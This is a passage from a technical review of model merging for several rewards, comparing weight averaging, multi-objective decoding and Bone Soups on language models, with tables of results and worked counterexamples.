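The turnover can also be useful. The best single model solved 66 of the hard problems at least once. A pool of interpolated models solved 79, and adding extrapolated models raised the total to 88, but the pools had more attempts in total than the single model. When both were limited to 250 attempts per problem, a pool of five models that included extrapolated ones still beat the best single model by 3.3%, although the researchers chose the pool using the same problems they scored it on.

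### Other interpolation curves

Few other studies have published scores along the whole path for more than one reward. Zheng and colleagues ran a second, less controlled test on the 7B model. One endpoint was trained to succeed on a single attempt and the other to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Interpolation traced a smooth curve between single-attempt success and success within 100 attempts. Extrapolation helped little, and the models at α = −0.5 and 1.5 were worse on both measures. The same values had been safe for the larger model on the first task, so the stable range must be measured for each pair.

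Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, found similar limits with a different training method. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct once for helpfulness and once for verbosity by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. He then combined the two updates, varying the mixing weight λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When he instead kept the full helpfulness update and added up to five times the verbosity update, some of the combined models lost most of their helpfulness or jumped from one behaviour to another. Replacing the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights during training gave smoother curves and a better trade-off. The reward scores come from only 100 prompts. Because the study compares training methods, it does not strictly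 test whether a combined model's rewards reach the straight line between the two fine-tuned models' rewards, or whether they match those of a model trained on a weighted sum of the rewards.

Weight interpolation failed in a control task. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers with different preferences, tests weight averaging on MO-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with two objectives. One teacher weighted the objectives 0.6 and 0.4, and the other 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers learned a reward model from each teacher, trained a policy on each reward model from the same initial weights, and interpolated between the two policies. Every averaged policy earned poor returns. The one that gave the first teacher's policy a weight of 0.8 had a mean return of about 2,332 by that teacher's standard and 1,485 by the other's.

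The two teachers rewarded almost the same behavior, so this failure suggests that similar rewards aren't enough to make averaging work, even when the policies start from identical weights. The humanoid models, which averaged well, had more in common because both continued training from a policy that could already run.

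## What in fine-tuning preserves or breaks the connection

Rame and colleagues require the network to be pre-trained, in addition to the identical starting weights that the two robot policies shared. They call this "the only condition" for linear mode connectivity because the property had held in transformers, convolutional networks and simple feed-forward networks, whether training changed all the weights, some of them or only low-rank adapters. Their one reservation, from earlier work, is that averaging may work better in networks with more trainable weights.

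Later experiments varied the length and method of fine-tuning. Most merged models fine-tuned on different tasks and measured a loss or a benchmark score, so only some are directly relevant to the condition for several rewards.

### Training length

Longer training can move the endpoint models further apart, and the largest possible dip between them grows with the square of that distance. Rame and colleagues therefore doubled the training for two of their tasks, from two passes through the data to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions. At several stages of training, they averaged the two specialists in different proportions and plotted the results on both rewards. The averaged models performed well throughout. This test used different rewards, but doubling the training is a modest change. For the summary models, training also changed only low-rank adapters, under a KL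 penalty, which probably kept the models close together.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) ran a much longer test in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 language models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights on five domains: mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They trained each expert on up to 10,000 examples from one domain, using low-rank adapters on a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The reference duration, T*, is the training step at which an expert's loss on 1,000 held-out examples from its domain was lowest. After T* an expert overfits, meaning it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. T* differs between domains and model sizes, so the researchers saved every expert at the same eight multiples of its own T*, from 0.25 to 5. They kept the learning rate constant so that the experts'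 weights would keep changing after T*.

Kozodoi and colleagues then measured the loss barrier between each pair of experts, using Frankle and colleagues' definition. Averaged over pairs, the barrier grew steadily with training but was still below 0.35 at five times T*. If the loss is the usual average negative log-probability per token, a rise of 0.35 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 30%. They consider this moderate and suggest that low-rank adapters keep the experts in one basin. However, the barrier is measured from the mean of the two experts' losses, so part of it may come from a difference between those losses. The average can also hide a pair with a high barrier.

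An equal average of all five experts was most accurate when they had trained for only 0.25 to 0.75 times T*. By five times T*, its mean accuracy over four domains had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points, and its accuracy in a single domain by up to 45 points. For the 4-billion-weight model, the average's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 25.5% at T* to 6%. Measuring barriers between pairs of experts can't rule out this decline, because it covers only the edges of the region that the five models span. Some of the decline may also come from the experts themselves, which had overfitted by then.

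Kozodoi and colleagues found that the experts were still useful when merged with TIES, a method that discards the smallest weight changes and, where experts change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only one direction. The merged model doesn't lie on the straight line between the experts or in the region of their plain averages. TIES merges were most accurate when the experts had been trained past T*, and the largest model's refusal rate reached 68.5% at three times T*. Horoi and colleagues reported in 2025 that overtraining harmed even TIES merges, in smaller models of other types. Both groups found that overtraining harms plain averages.

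Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, looked for the point at which interpolation fails. They fine-tuned all the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct on worked mathematics solutions, saved 15 checkpoints over 20,000 steps, and interpolated between the starting model and each checkpoint. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed smoothly along every path. This result covers a single score, and interpolating between a starting model and its fine-tuned version is easier than interpolating between two specialists.

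Their other example does fail. Qwen2.5-Coder descends from the general language model Qwen2.5, but its developers trained it on about 5.5 trillion more tokens, an amount typical of pre-training. Baumann and colleagues interpolated between the two released models and tested the resulting models on programming problems and four general benchmarks. The table gives the scores for the 7-billion-weight versions, where λ is the share of the Coder model. The last column adds the chord.

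| Score (%) | Qwen2.5 | λ = 0.4 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Chord at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (MBPP) | 63.4 | 18.2 | 68.8 | 65.6 |
| Mean of four general benchmarks | 68.8 | 43.8 | 65.1 | 67.3 |

Both scores fall far below the chord, and the averages were also worse than both endpoints in the versions with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Shared pre-training is therefore not enough to preserve the connection if the later training is long enough. The 20,000 steps that did not break the connection covered at most 0.66 billion tokens, less than an eight-thousandth of the Coder model's extra data. The breaking point could lie anywhere between those two amounts, and it probably also depends on the learning rate.

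### Training method

The experiments in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* keep the starting model and the source of the training data fixed and change the training objective. A stronger model wrote several solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these solutions in six ways:

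- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates every solution.
- RFT imitates only the correct ones.
- RIFT weights each solution by its reward.
- DFT weights each token by the probability that the model already gives it.
- Offline GRPO compares each solution's reward with those of the other solutions to the same problem.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of solutions, as in Erdogan's experiments.

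All six trained low-rank adapters. To test a path, the researchers interpolated between two models' weight changes and measured the cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability per token) of the correct final answer to a GSM8K problem, placed straight after the question with no working in between. This is a single loss that none of the models had trained on in that form.

The loss changed steadily on the paths between SFT, DFT, RIFT and offline GRPO. From SFT to offline GRPO, for example, it rose from 2.06 to 4.93. On the path from RIFT to DPO, the researchers report a "sharp non-monotonic barrier" in the half nearer DPO, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, and they found the same pattern with a Llama model. But 8.64 is the loss of the DPO model itself. The published values don't peak before that endpoint, so on those values the path would have no barrier above the worse endpoint.

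The researchers also warn that the measure is sensitive to response length. The DPO model's correct answers to competition problems had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT. A model that usually writes a long solution first gives a low probability to a bare answer, even if it would eventually reach that answer. On the same GSM8K problems, the DPO model had the worst loss of the six models but the best accuracy, at 93.5% compared with 87% to 88% for the others. The researchers maintain that interpolation destroys the solution even after allowing for length. Measuring accuracy along the path would test that claim better.

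The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO objective. The DPO run used a learning rate ten times smaller than the other runs and trained on about 1,800 pairs, while the other methods used about 75,000 solutions. Its total weight change was about 13 times smaller, so the DPO model stayed close to the starting model. The path from RIFT to DPO is therefore almost the same as the path from RIFT back to the starting model, and the high loss near the DPO end may largely be the starting model's own loss.

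In a control experiment that gave a clearer result, the researchers ran SFT twice with different random seeds and compared the directions of the two weight changes by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Yet there was no barrier between the two models, and the loss at the midpoint differed by only 0.004. Fine-tuned models can therefore be connected even when their weights changed in very different directions.

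Rame and colleagues also compared training methods in their object-finding task by training a second set of specialists without reinforcement learning. The average of the reinforcement learning specialists was clearly better than the average of the second set. This could mean that reinforcement learning produces weights that combine well, or only that it produced better specialists in this task.

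### Sparse updates and interference

In 2026, two groups compared reinforcement learning with SFT in language models and reached opposite conclusions. Both studied rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined public models and found that reinforcement learning generally left more weights almost unchanged than SFT did. In three reinforcement learning models with 7 billion weights, between 47% and 86% of the weights had changed by less than 0.00001. The range was 2% to 22% for three SFT models of the same size, although the figure was 60% for one smaller SFT model. The updates of two reinforcement learning models, both trained for mathematics, were nearly at right angles to each other in every layer.

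Wu and colleagues merged two reinforcement learning models and, separately, two SFT models, using several methods. They compared each merged model's GSM8K accuracy with the mean accuracy of its two parents, which is the midpoint of the chord when the weights are averaged equally. The merged reinforcement learning models scored below this mean with every method, while the merged SFT models scored above it. Wu and colleagues conclude that each reinforcement learning run finds its own narrow shortcut through weight space, and that mixing two shortcuts disrupts both.

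The merged model does fall short of the chord here, but the comparison covers only one score and one pair of models of each kind. Different teams had trained the public models with different data and algorithms. The SFT parents also started with low accuracy, which left more room for improvement.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained their own models under more uniform conditions. For each of five tasks, they fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B specialist with SFT and another with standard GRPO, in which the model learns from its own responses. They then merged each specialist separately with each of the other four trained by the same method. The table shows each specialist's score on its own task and the average score of its four merged models on that task.

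| Task | SFT specialist | SFT averaged | GRPO specialist | GRPO averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 52.0 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| Code | 60.5 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 61.7 |
| Instruction following | 63.9 | 49.2 | 90.0 | 84.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37.8 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 54.4 |

Averaging reduced the overall performance of the SFT models by 22% and that of the GRPO models by 17%. With TIES, the reductions were 19% and 7.1%. In smaller sets of tasks, reinforcement learning kept its advantage with two other algorithms and with two other base models.

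These losses are measured relative to the specialist rather than the chord. A specialist's partner normally scores lower on the specialist's task, so even a model exactly on the chord would show a loss. On the puzzle task, however, the scores are low enough to show that some averages fell below the chord. The GRPO puzzle specialist scored 85.2 and no partner can score below zero, so the midpoint of the chord is at least 42.6. The four equal averages had a mean of only 37.8, so at least one of them was below the chord. The same is true for the SFT puzzle specialist, where the mean was 30.8 and the midpoint is at least 43.1. The models shared an initialisation, and each GRPO model had trained on its own reward, so this is evidence against Hypothesis 1 in a setting close to its own. The main difference from a rewarded soup is that the training prompts also varied between models.

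Ren and colleagues attribute the benefit of reinforcement learning over SFT partly to its smaller updates. For mathematics, the weight change had a length of 6.5 after SFT and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. It was 2.36 after SFT on the model's own correct answers, which suggests that learning from its own outputs accounts for much of the difference. Reinforcement learning also slows down as a model masters a task. Each update is proportional to the advantage, which is a response's reward minus a baseline, and the average size of the advantage is at most the standard deviation of the reward. For a pass-or-fail reward, this limit is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time.

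To separate the effects of interference and distance, one experiment moved SFT and reinforcement learning specialists towards a merged model and, for comparison, the same distance in a random direction. The random change did little harm to either. Moving towards the merged model damaged the SFT specialist but not the reinforcement learning one, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

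The main difference between the two studies is that Wu and colleagues merge models with the same skill and compare the result's performance with the parents' mean, whereas Ren and colleagues merge models with different skills and compare it with the better parent's. Ren and colleagues also interpret updates at right angles as not interfering with each other, while Wu and colleagues take them as a sign that two models have little in common.

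Simple arithmetic may explain part of the conflict. If two models have updates δ_1 and δ_2 from the starting weights θ_0, their equal average is

θ_0 + ½δ_1 + ½δ_2.

Updates at right angles don't cancel, but averaging two models still halves each update. If both updates have the same length, their average is only 71% as long as either, and for five such models it is 45%. A skill that needs the full update may disappear at half strength. This would explain why the GRPO models did much better with TIES, which doesn't dilute a change made by only one model. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the reinforcement learning models that Wu and colleagues merged lost accuracy with TIES too. Merging can also fail without sparse updates. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work on the RAM-Merging method, in which merged agents deteriorated even though their updates were about as dense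 as those of SFT.

Checkpoints from a single run may be easier to combine. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strongest directions of one checkpoint's update and takes the rest from another's. On a 2024 mathematics competition, combining checkpoints with 50.8% and 47.5% accuracy produced a model with 54.2%. The combined model lies off the straight line between the two checkpoints, so the result shows that their updates are compatible but doesn't test linear mode connectivity.

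### Different strategies for the same task

In 2022, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of one pre-trained language model as text classifiers and found large loss barriers between some that had trained on the same task. The models formed clusters, and only models in the same cluster were connected. On specially written test sentences, models in one cluster behaved as if they used only which words were present, while those in another relied on simple rules about syntax.

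The barriers were in the loss on a single task. If the explanation is general, it also matters for rewards, because two models could learn different ways of solving a problem whether they were trained on different rewards or the same one.

More recent experiments give only indirect evidence on whether a difference in strategy breaks the connection. In the offline reasoning study, the DPO model checked its work in all nine of its correct competition answers, while the SFT model did so in none of its three. The barrier reported near the DPO model could reflect this difference, but it could also arise because the loss measure penalises longer answers, and checking adds length. Interpolation between the programming models of Zheng and colleagues was smooth even when the models tended to choose different kinds of algorithm, which suggests that a difference in strategy need not create a barrier.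 Neither group sorted its models by strategy before interpolating, as a proper repetition of the 2022 experiment would require.

### Interpolation towards the starting model

Rewarded soups trade off several rewards, but even a single reward can conflict with keeping a model close to its starting point. With a KL penalty, developers have to choose the compromise before training, and each value of the penalty's weight β needs its own run. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) instead get a range of compromises by interpolating linearly between the starting weights and the fine-tuned weights.

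They trained Gemma 7B as a conversational assistant in three stages:

1. Train two models on the same reward, with the prompts in a different order. The KL penalty compares each model with a running average of its own earlier weights, so the restraint gradually loosens.
2. Merge the two models by spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc instead of a straight line.
3. Interpolate linearly between the starting model and the merged model, θ_η = (1 − η) θ_init + η θ_merged.

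At η = 1, the model has a high reward and a high KL divergence from the reference model. At η = 0, the divergence is zero, but the model loses its gain in reward. As η decreased, the divergence fell proportionally faster than the reward, so the intermediate models had better trade-offs between reward and divergence than those reached during the training runs.

The divergence is zero at the starting model and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and, in a quadratic approximation, it grows roughly as η². At η = 0.3 it is about 9% of its final value, but if the reward rises in a straight line, the model already has 30% of the gain. If closeness to the starting model is treated as a second reward, it therefore lies well above the straight line between its endpoint values. The condition for linear mode connectivity then depends only on whether the ordinary reward stays on or above the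 line between its own endpoint values.

Ramé and colleagues plotted reward against divergence, so their curves show a good trade-off but don't test each quantity separately. Longer training improved the trade-off even at low divergence, provided η was smaller. This agrees with the smooth paths from SmolLM2 to its long-trained versions.

WARP's second stage merges the models spherically because their updates were almost at right angles, even though both runs had maximised the same reward. A linear average would have shortened the combined update to 71% of the length of the originals, while the halfway point of the arc keeps the full length. In the experiments, spherical merging gave higher rewards and linear merging gave lower divergence. Rewarded soups are linear averages, so a soup of models with nearly perpendicular updates lies closer to the starting model than those models do. The main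 experiments don't test whether models with different rewards are connected, because both models share a reward and only WARP's third stage is linear.

Interpolating between a specialist and the starting model also can't replace interpolating between specialists. When Rame and colleagues interpolated their BLEU1 and ROUGE captioning models back towards the starting model, they recovered only a small part of the front between the two rewards.

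Baumann and colleagues also interpolated linearly between weights, in their case to limit forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four kinds of reasoning puzzle in alternating blocks, and after each block kept only a fraction of the weight change. With SFT in blocks of 32 examples, keeping 40% of each change raised the average improvement over the four tasks from 30.4 to 41.5 percentage points. With GRPO the best fraction was 60%, but discarding the rest recovered little performance on the other tasks, probably because GRPO had disrupted them less. This result supports Ren and colleagues' view of reinforcement learning, although it concerns successive updates to one model.

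### How strong the evidence is

| Factor | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer fine-tuning | Barriers between pairs grow slowly; equal averages of several experts get much worse | Moderate for loss and accuracy; only a twofold increase tested with different rewards |
| Further training on trillions of tokens | Breaks the connection | Strong for one model family at three sizes, with two scores |
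| DPO instead of other offline methods | Possibly harmful | Weak: one loss, affected by response length and a smaller learning rate |
| Reinforcement learning instead of SFT | Disputed | Mixed: below the chord in one pair, but smaller losses than SFT in controlled merges |
| Different strategies | Can separate models trained on the same task | Moderate for the loss of text classifiers; indirect for rewards |
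| Interpolation towards the starting model | Usually smooth; trades reward for closeness | Fairly strong after ordinary fine-tuning, but mostly from paths with one reward or score |

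## When averaged weights miss the best trade-offs

Even when performance doesn't collapse along the line between two specialists' weights, the best compromise for a user may lie off that line. In the captioning experiment, adding a scalarised model to the mixture gave a better front, which suggested as much. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that this can happen even when every specialist is exactly optimal for its own reward. For training with a KL penalty, and with most related penalties, there are networks, rewards and preference weights μ for which no average of the specialists' weights is optimal.

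They refute the claim that the soup contains an optimal model for every μ. They label this claim "Hypothesis 1", but in Rame and colleagues' terms it is the conclusion of Lemma 1, which depends on Hypothesis 2. The claim is separate from the chord condition. Each objective in the theorem is a reward minus its penalty, because training maximises that difference rather than the reward alone.

### The optimum averages log-probabilities

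With a KL penalty of weight β, the model that maximises reward R_i minus the penalty gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(R_i(y|x) / β).

Someone who has this model and the reference model can therefore work backwards. The reward of every answer is β log[π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], plus a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Replacing R_i with the weighted sum Σ μ_i R_i gives the best model for a user with preference weights μ:

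log π*(y|x) = Σ μ_i log π_i(y|x) + constant.

The best compromise averages the specialists' log-probabilities, weighted by the user's preferences. Averaging their model weights gives the same result only if the log-probabilities depend linearly on those weights. Shi and colleagues point out that this holds, for example, when fine-tuning changes only a final linear projection layer. When fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, the two averages agree only approximately.

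This argument depends on the KL penalty. Suppose there is no penalty and a prompt has four possible answers. Answer A earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and answer B earns the reverse. Either C or D earns 0.5 on both rewards, and the other earns 0 on both. The first specialist always answers A and the second always answers B, regardless of whether C or D is better. A user who values both rewards equally would prefer the better of C and D, but the two specialists contain no information about which it is. Any method that combines only the finished models can therefore fail here, whether it averages weights or probabilities. With the penalty, every answer keeps some probability, which depends on its reward.

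### A network with three answers

The counterexample for the KL penalty has one prompt with three possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. Reward i is 1 for answer i and 0 for the other two, and β is 1. The network has two layers with three ReLU hidden units between them, and it converts its three logits into probabilities.

Specialist i has a first-layer weight of 1 into hidden unit i and a second-layer weight of 1 from that unit to answer i. All its other weights are 0. It therefore gives answer i a logit of 1 and the others a logit of 0, which is exactly optimal for reward i. Averaging the three specialists scales both weights on the path to answer i by λ_i. The network multiplies them together, so the logits become

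(λ_1², λ_2², λ_3²).

Now take a user with μ = (0, 1/3, 2/3). By the formula above, the optimal logits are (t, t + 1/3, t + 2/3), where t can be any constant because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. To match them, the coefficients would have to be the square roots of these values, and because they sum to 1,

√t + √(t + 1/3) + √(t + 2/3) = 1.

Since t equals λ_1², it can't be negative. The left side is smallest at t = 0, where it is already 1.39, so no choice of λ gives the optimal model.

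The theorem doesn't give the size of this user's loss, but a separate calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a small value for this network. The optimal model has a reward minus penalty of 0.370, and the best average, about 30% of model 2 and 70% of model 3, reaches 0.366. The reference model has 0.333, so the best average achieves nearly 90% of the possible improvement.

The failure also depends on which weights produce each specialist's behaviour. If all three specialists have the same first layer, with every weight equal to 1, and differ only in their second layers, each behaves exactly as before. But the averaged logits are now (λ_1, λ_2, λ_3), and setting λ = μ gives the exact optimum for every user. In the original version, each specialist relies on a hidden unit that the others don't use. This is less likely when the specialists are fine-tuned from a shared initialisation, which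 the theorem doesn't assume.

For penalties other than KL, Shi and colleagues use an even simpler network in which averaging weights is the same as averaging log-probabilities. Averaging fails there because the optimum under those penalties is not an average of log-probabilities. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for weight averaging by proving that counterexamples exist, but it doesn't show that trained language models behave like them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier soups achieved competitive results.

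### Reward with and without the penalty

The same network can also be used to test the chord condition, which Shi and colleagues don't do. The figures below, again from a separate calculation, compare three ways to combine models 1 and 2 in equal parts, scored on reward 1.

| Combination | Reward 1 | KL penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 0.360 | 0.007 | 0.353 |
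| Averaged log-probabilities | 0.384 | 0.024 | 0.359 |
| Random choice between the models | 0.394 | 0.036 | 0.358 |
| Chord | 0.394 | 0.123 | 0.271 |

On reward alone, the averaged weights score 0.360, below the chord's 0.394, so Hypothesis 1 fails. With the penalty included, they score 0.353, above the chord's 0.271, so the hypothesis holds. Averaging shrinks the logits from 1 to 0.25, which brings the network close to the reference model and removes nearly all of the penalty but only some of the reward.

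Averaging the two models' log-probabilities gives a model that is exactly optimal for a user who values the two penalised objectives equally, yet this model also falls below the chord on raw reward. A test that measures only reward would reject it. Rame and colleagues state their condition in terms of reward, and most published fronts plot reward alone. A shortfall on such a plot may mean that the averaged model is worse, or only that it has stayed closer to its starting point. Reporting each model's KL divergence from the starting point would distinguish these two cases.

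### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum into a method called multi-objective decoding. At every step, each specialist computes the log-probability of each possible next token. The method averages these log-probabilities across specialists, weighted by μ, and picks the token with the highest average. The specialists need a common tokeniser but not a common architecture or initialisation, so Shi and colleagues could combine models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose weights can't be averaged.

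The method is only approximately optimal in practice, because the formula applies to complete answers but the method chooses one token at a time. The specialists are also imperfect. Suppose that each specialist's log-probability for every complete answer is within L of its ideal value, and that no specialist, real or ideal, is further than C from the reference model in KL divergence. Then the loss is at most 2e^C · L, in units of β. Errors add up over an answer, and an error of 0.01 per token could reach L = 2 over 200 tokens, so the bound is of little use for long answers.

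In the main comparison, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and tested the combinations on 2,000 prompts. The table gives the scores for equal coefficients, with the chord added.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
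| Chord | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Averaged weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Multi-objective decoding has a mean score of 0.44 and weight averaging 0.39, which the paper reports as a 12.8% improvement. The percentage depends on where each reward model places its zero, so the difference of 0.05 points is more meaningful. Shi and colleagues also tried nine unequal weightings. Weight averaging scored higher in three of the ten comparisons, all with a helpfulness coefficient of at least 0.4.

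These scores also test Hypothesis 1 on real language models, and the hypothesis fails. At equal coefficients, the averaged weights score below the chord on harmlessness and humour. At each of the ten weightings, at least one reward is below its chord. The largest shortfall per weighting ranges from 0.02, which could easily be noise, to 0.27. Helpfulness is usually above its chord and the other two are usually below, so averaging seems to favour the helpfulness specialist more than its coefficient suggests.

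The averages were still not necessarily bad compromises. If choosing at random between specialists matched the equal average on helpfulness and harmlessness, it would score at most 0.30 on humour, while the equal average scored 0.46.

In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues trained three copies of Mistral-7B, one each on preference pairs for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They stopped training early and ran the experiment with four different penalties. The test used only 200 prompts, but in all four versions the equal-weight average scored lower on both complexity and verbosity than any of the three specialists. With the KL penalty, for instance, its verbosity score was 41.9, while the specialists scored between 44.4 and 44.9. With the same penalty, multi-objective decoding beat all three specialists on all three training objectives.

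Its main disadvantage is that every specialist has to process every token, so three specialists take about three times the computation of one averaged network. Memory is less of a problem if the specialists are low-rank adapters on a shared base model. Kong and colleagues estimate that LLaMA-2-7B needs about 14 GB and each adapter adds 0.19 GB.

### Negative coefficients

Combining log-probabilities also works with coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues tested this on a helpful model and a harmless one by raising the first coefficient from 1 to 5 and lowering the second from 0 to −4. A negative coefficient reverses the reward, and the harmlessness score of multi-objective decoding fell as expected, from −8.3 to −14.9, while the text remained fluent.

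In the example Shi and colleagues published, weight averaging still gave a readable answer with coefficients of 2 and −1, but from 3 and −2 onwards it repeated a single word. Models in the extrapolation experiments on program code also broke down some distance beyond the endpoints. Shi and colleagues note that anyone who has a model fine-tuned for harmlessness and can decode with negative coefficients could make a harmful one.

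### No stable ranking between the methods

Other comparisons show less of an advantage for multi-objective decoding. Kong and colleagues compared it with plain weight averaging on three tasks, using μ as the coefficients for both methods. The mean utilities were almost equal, at 0.751 and 0.750 for safety-critical questions, 0.670 and 0.665 for summaries, and 0.700 and 0.701 for an assistant.

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite of the 2024 result. They trained three adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and tested several methods at seven weightings with 120 prompts each. Another language model scored the answers for quality, safety and honesty. The harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low, was 0.708 for the weight averages and 0.474 for multi-objective decoding, which refused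 two thirds of the prompts.

This is weak evidence about the two ways of combining models. When all the weight is on helpfulness, both methods reduce to the helpfulness specialist, yet their scores were 0.688 and 0.494. The difference must come from something other than how the models are combined, such as the text generation settings.

The same data are more informative about soups. Of the seven weightings, three are single specialists and four are true averages:

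| Model | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 0.688 |
| Honesty specialist | 0.720 |
| Harmlessness specialist | 0.543 |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 0.714 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.760 |
| Honesty and harmlessness | 0.732 |
| All three | 0.763 |

Karmakar and colleagues attribute the low score at pure harmlessness to weight averaging, but that model is the harmlessness adapter alone, which refuses too much. Mixing in either of the other adapters recovers most of the loss, and three of the four averages are better balanced than any single-reward adapter. The harmonic mean favours balance, though, so these figures don't show how each reward compares with its chord, the straight line between its values at the two endpoints.

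The soup's weakness was that its points were unevenly spaced along the front. Schott's spacing, which measures how uneven the gaps are between neighbouring points, was 0.087 for the soup and 0.002 to 0.007 for the other methods. A user who moves λ in equal steps may therefore see little change at one step and a large change at the next. The soup still had the second-largest hypervolume, at 0.506 (larger is better). Even spacing isn't always good, because it can result from points lying close together, as Karmakar and colleagues admit is partly the case for their own method.

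The Swiss-Knife method had the largest hypervolume, 0.580. A small model proposes seven continuations, the three adapters score them, and the method compares the candidates in pairs to choose one. This is slow, at 2.1 tokens per second, compared with 8.1 for multi-objective decoding and 24.5 for the base model. An averaged network should be about as fast as the base model.

### Training the endpoints on mixed rewards

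If the aim is to keep a single ordinary network, one remedy is to choose better endpoints. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, train each endpoint on a mixture of all the rewards, as SAGE did with its two driving experts. For n rewards, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a share β between 0.5 and 1. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.)
2. Train endpoint i on a reward that gives R_i the share β and divides the rest equally among the other rewards.
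3. Arrange these shares in a matrix B, with one column for each endpoint. For a user with preference weights μ, solve Bλ = μ for the coefficients λ.
4. Average the endpoint models with those coefficients.

The third step accounts for how each endpoint already reflects every reward to some degree. With two rewards, it gives the same coefficients as the formula for SAGE's experts. If β = 0.7, a user with μ = (0.9, 0.1) gets λ = (1.5, −0.5), so a strong preference requires extrapolating beyond the endpoints.

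Xie and colleagues illustrate the idea with two weights, x and y, and the rewards

R_1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and R_2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The two rewards have their maxima at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The best point for a user who values both rewards equally is (2, −0.6), but averaging the two maxima equally gives (2, 0). If the endpoints are instead trained on 60:40 mixtures of the rewards, their average is about (2, −0.58), very close to the optimum.

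The table below separates the effect of the endpoints from that of the coefficients, which the example doesn't do, and adds a user who cares only about the first reward. Each figure shows how far the user's weighted reward falls below the optimum.

| Method | Equal preferences | First reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Pure endpoints, λ = μ | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pure endpoints, best single λ | 0.26 | 0 |
| 60:40 endpoints, λ from Bλ = μ | 0.001 | 0.87 |
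| Pure endpoints, separate λ for x and y | 0 | 0 |

Choosing a better λ removes about 70% of the first loss without more training. The mixed endpoints remove nearly all of it but do badly for the user with one-sided preferences, who now needs coefficients of 3 and −2. A larger β would reduce this problem. Xie and colleagues warn that a small β makes the endpoints too similar, which they say harms linear mode connectivity. The extreme coefficients are a more likely cause of poor results, because similar endpoints should be easier to average.

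The measured gains were still substantial. The table gives hypervolumes for LLaMA-2-7B, where larger is better.

| Trade-off | Rewarded soup | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless answers | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous answers | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

On three trade-offs in long-form question answering with a smaller model, T5-large, the hypervolume rose from 0.28 to 0.35, from 0.82 to 0.86 and from 0.17 to 0.20. When Xie and colleagues skipped the third step of the procedure and used μ directly as the coefficients for the mixed-reward endpoints, the results were worse than an ordinary rewarded soup on one of these trade-offs and only slightly better on the other two.

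Some of the gain may come from a separate step, in which Bone Soups moves the averaged model further from the starting model. This step increases the total weight change by a fraction α, which Xie and colleagues chose using validation data. Averaging often makes the weight change smaller, so the same step might also improve an ordinary soup.

There is still only one full training run per reward, but each run has to evaluate all the reward models. Choosing β takes more compute. Xie and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, training each set of endpoints for 20% of the usual steps. This adds 60% of the training in a full set of runs, or less if the best set continues from where it stopped.

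### Separate coefficients for each weight

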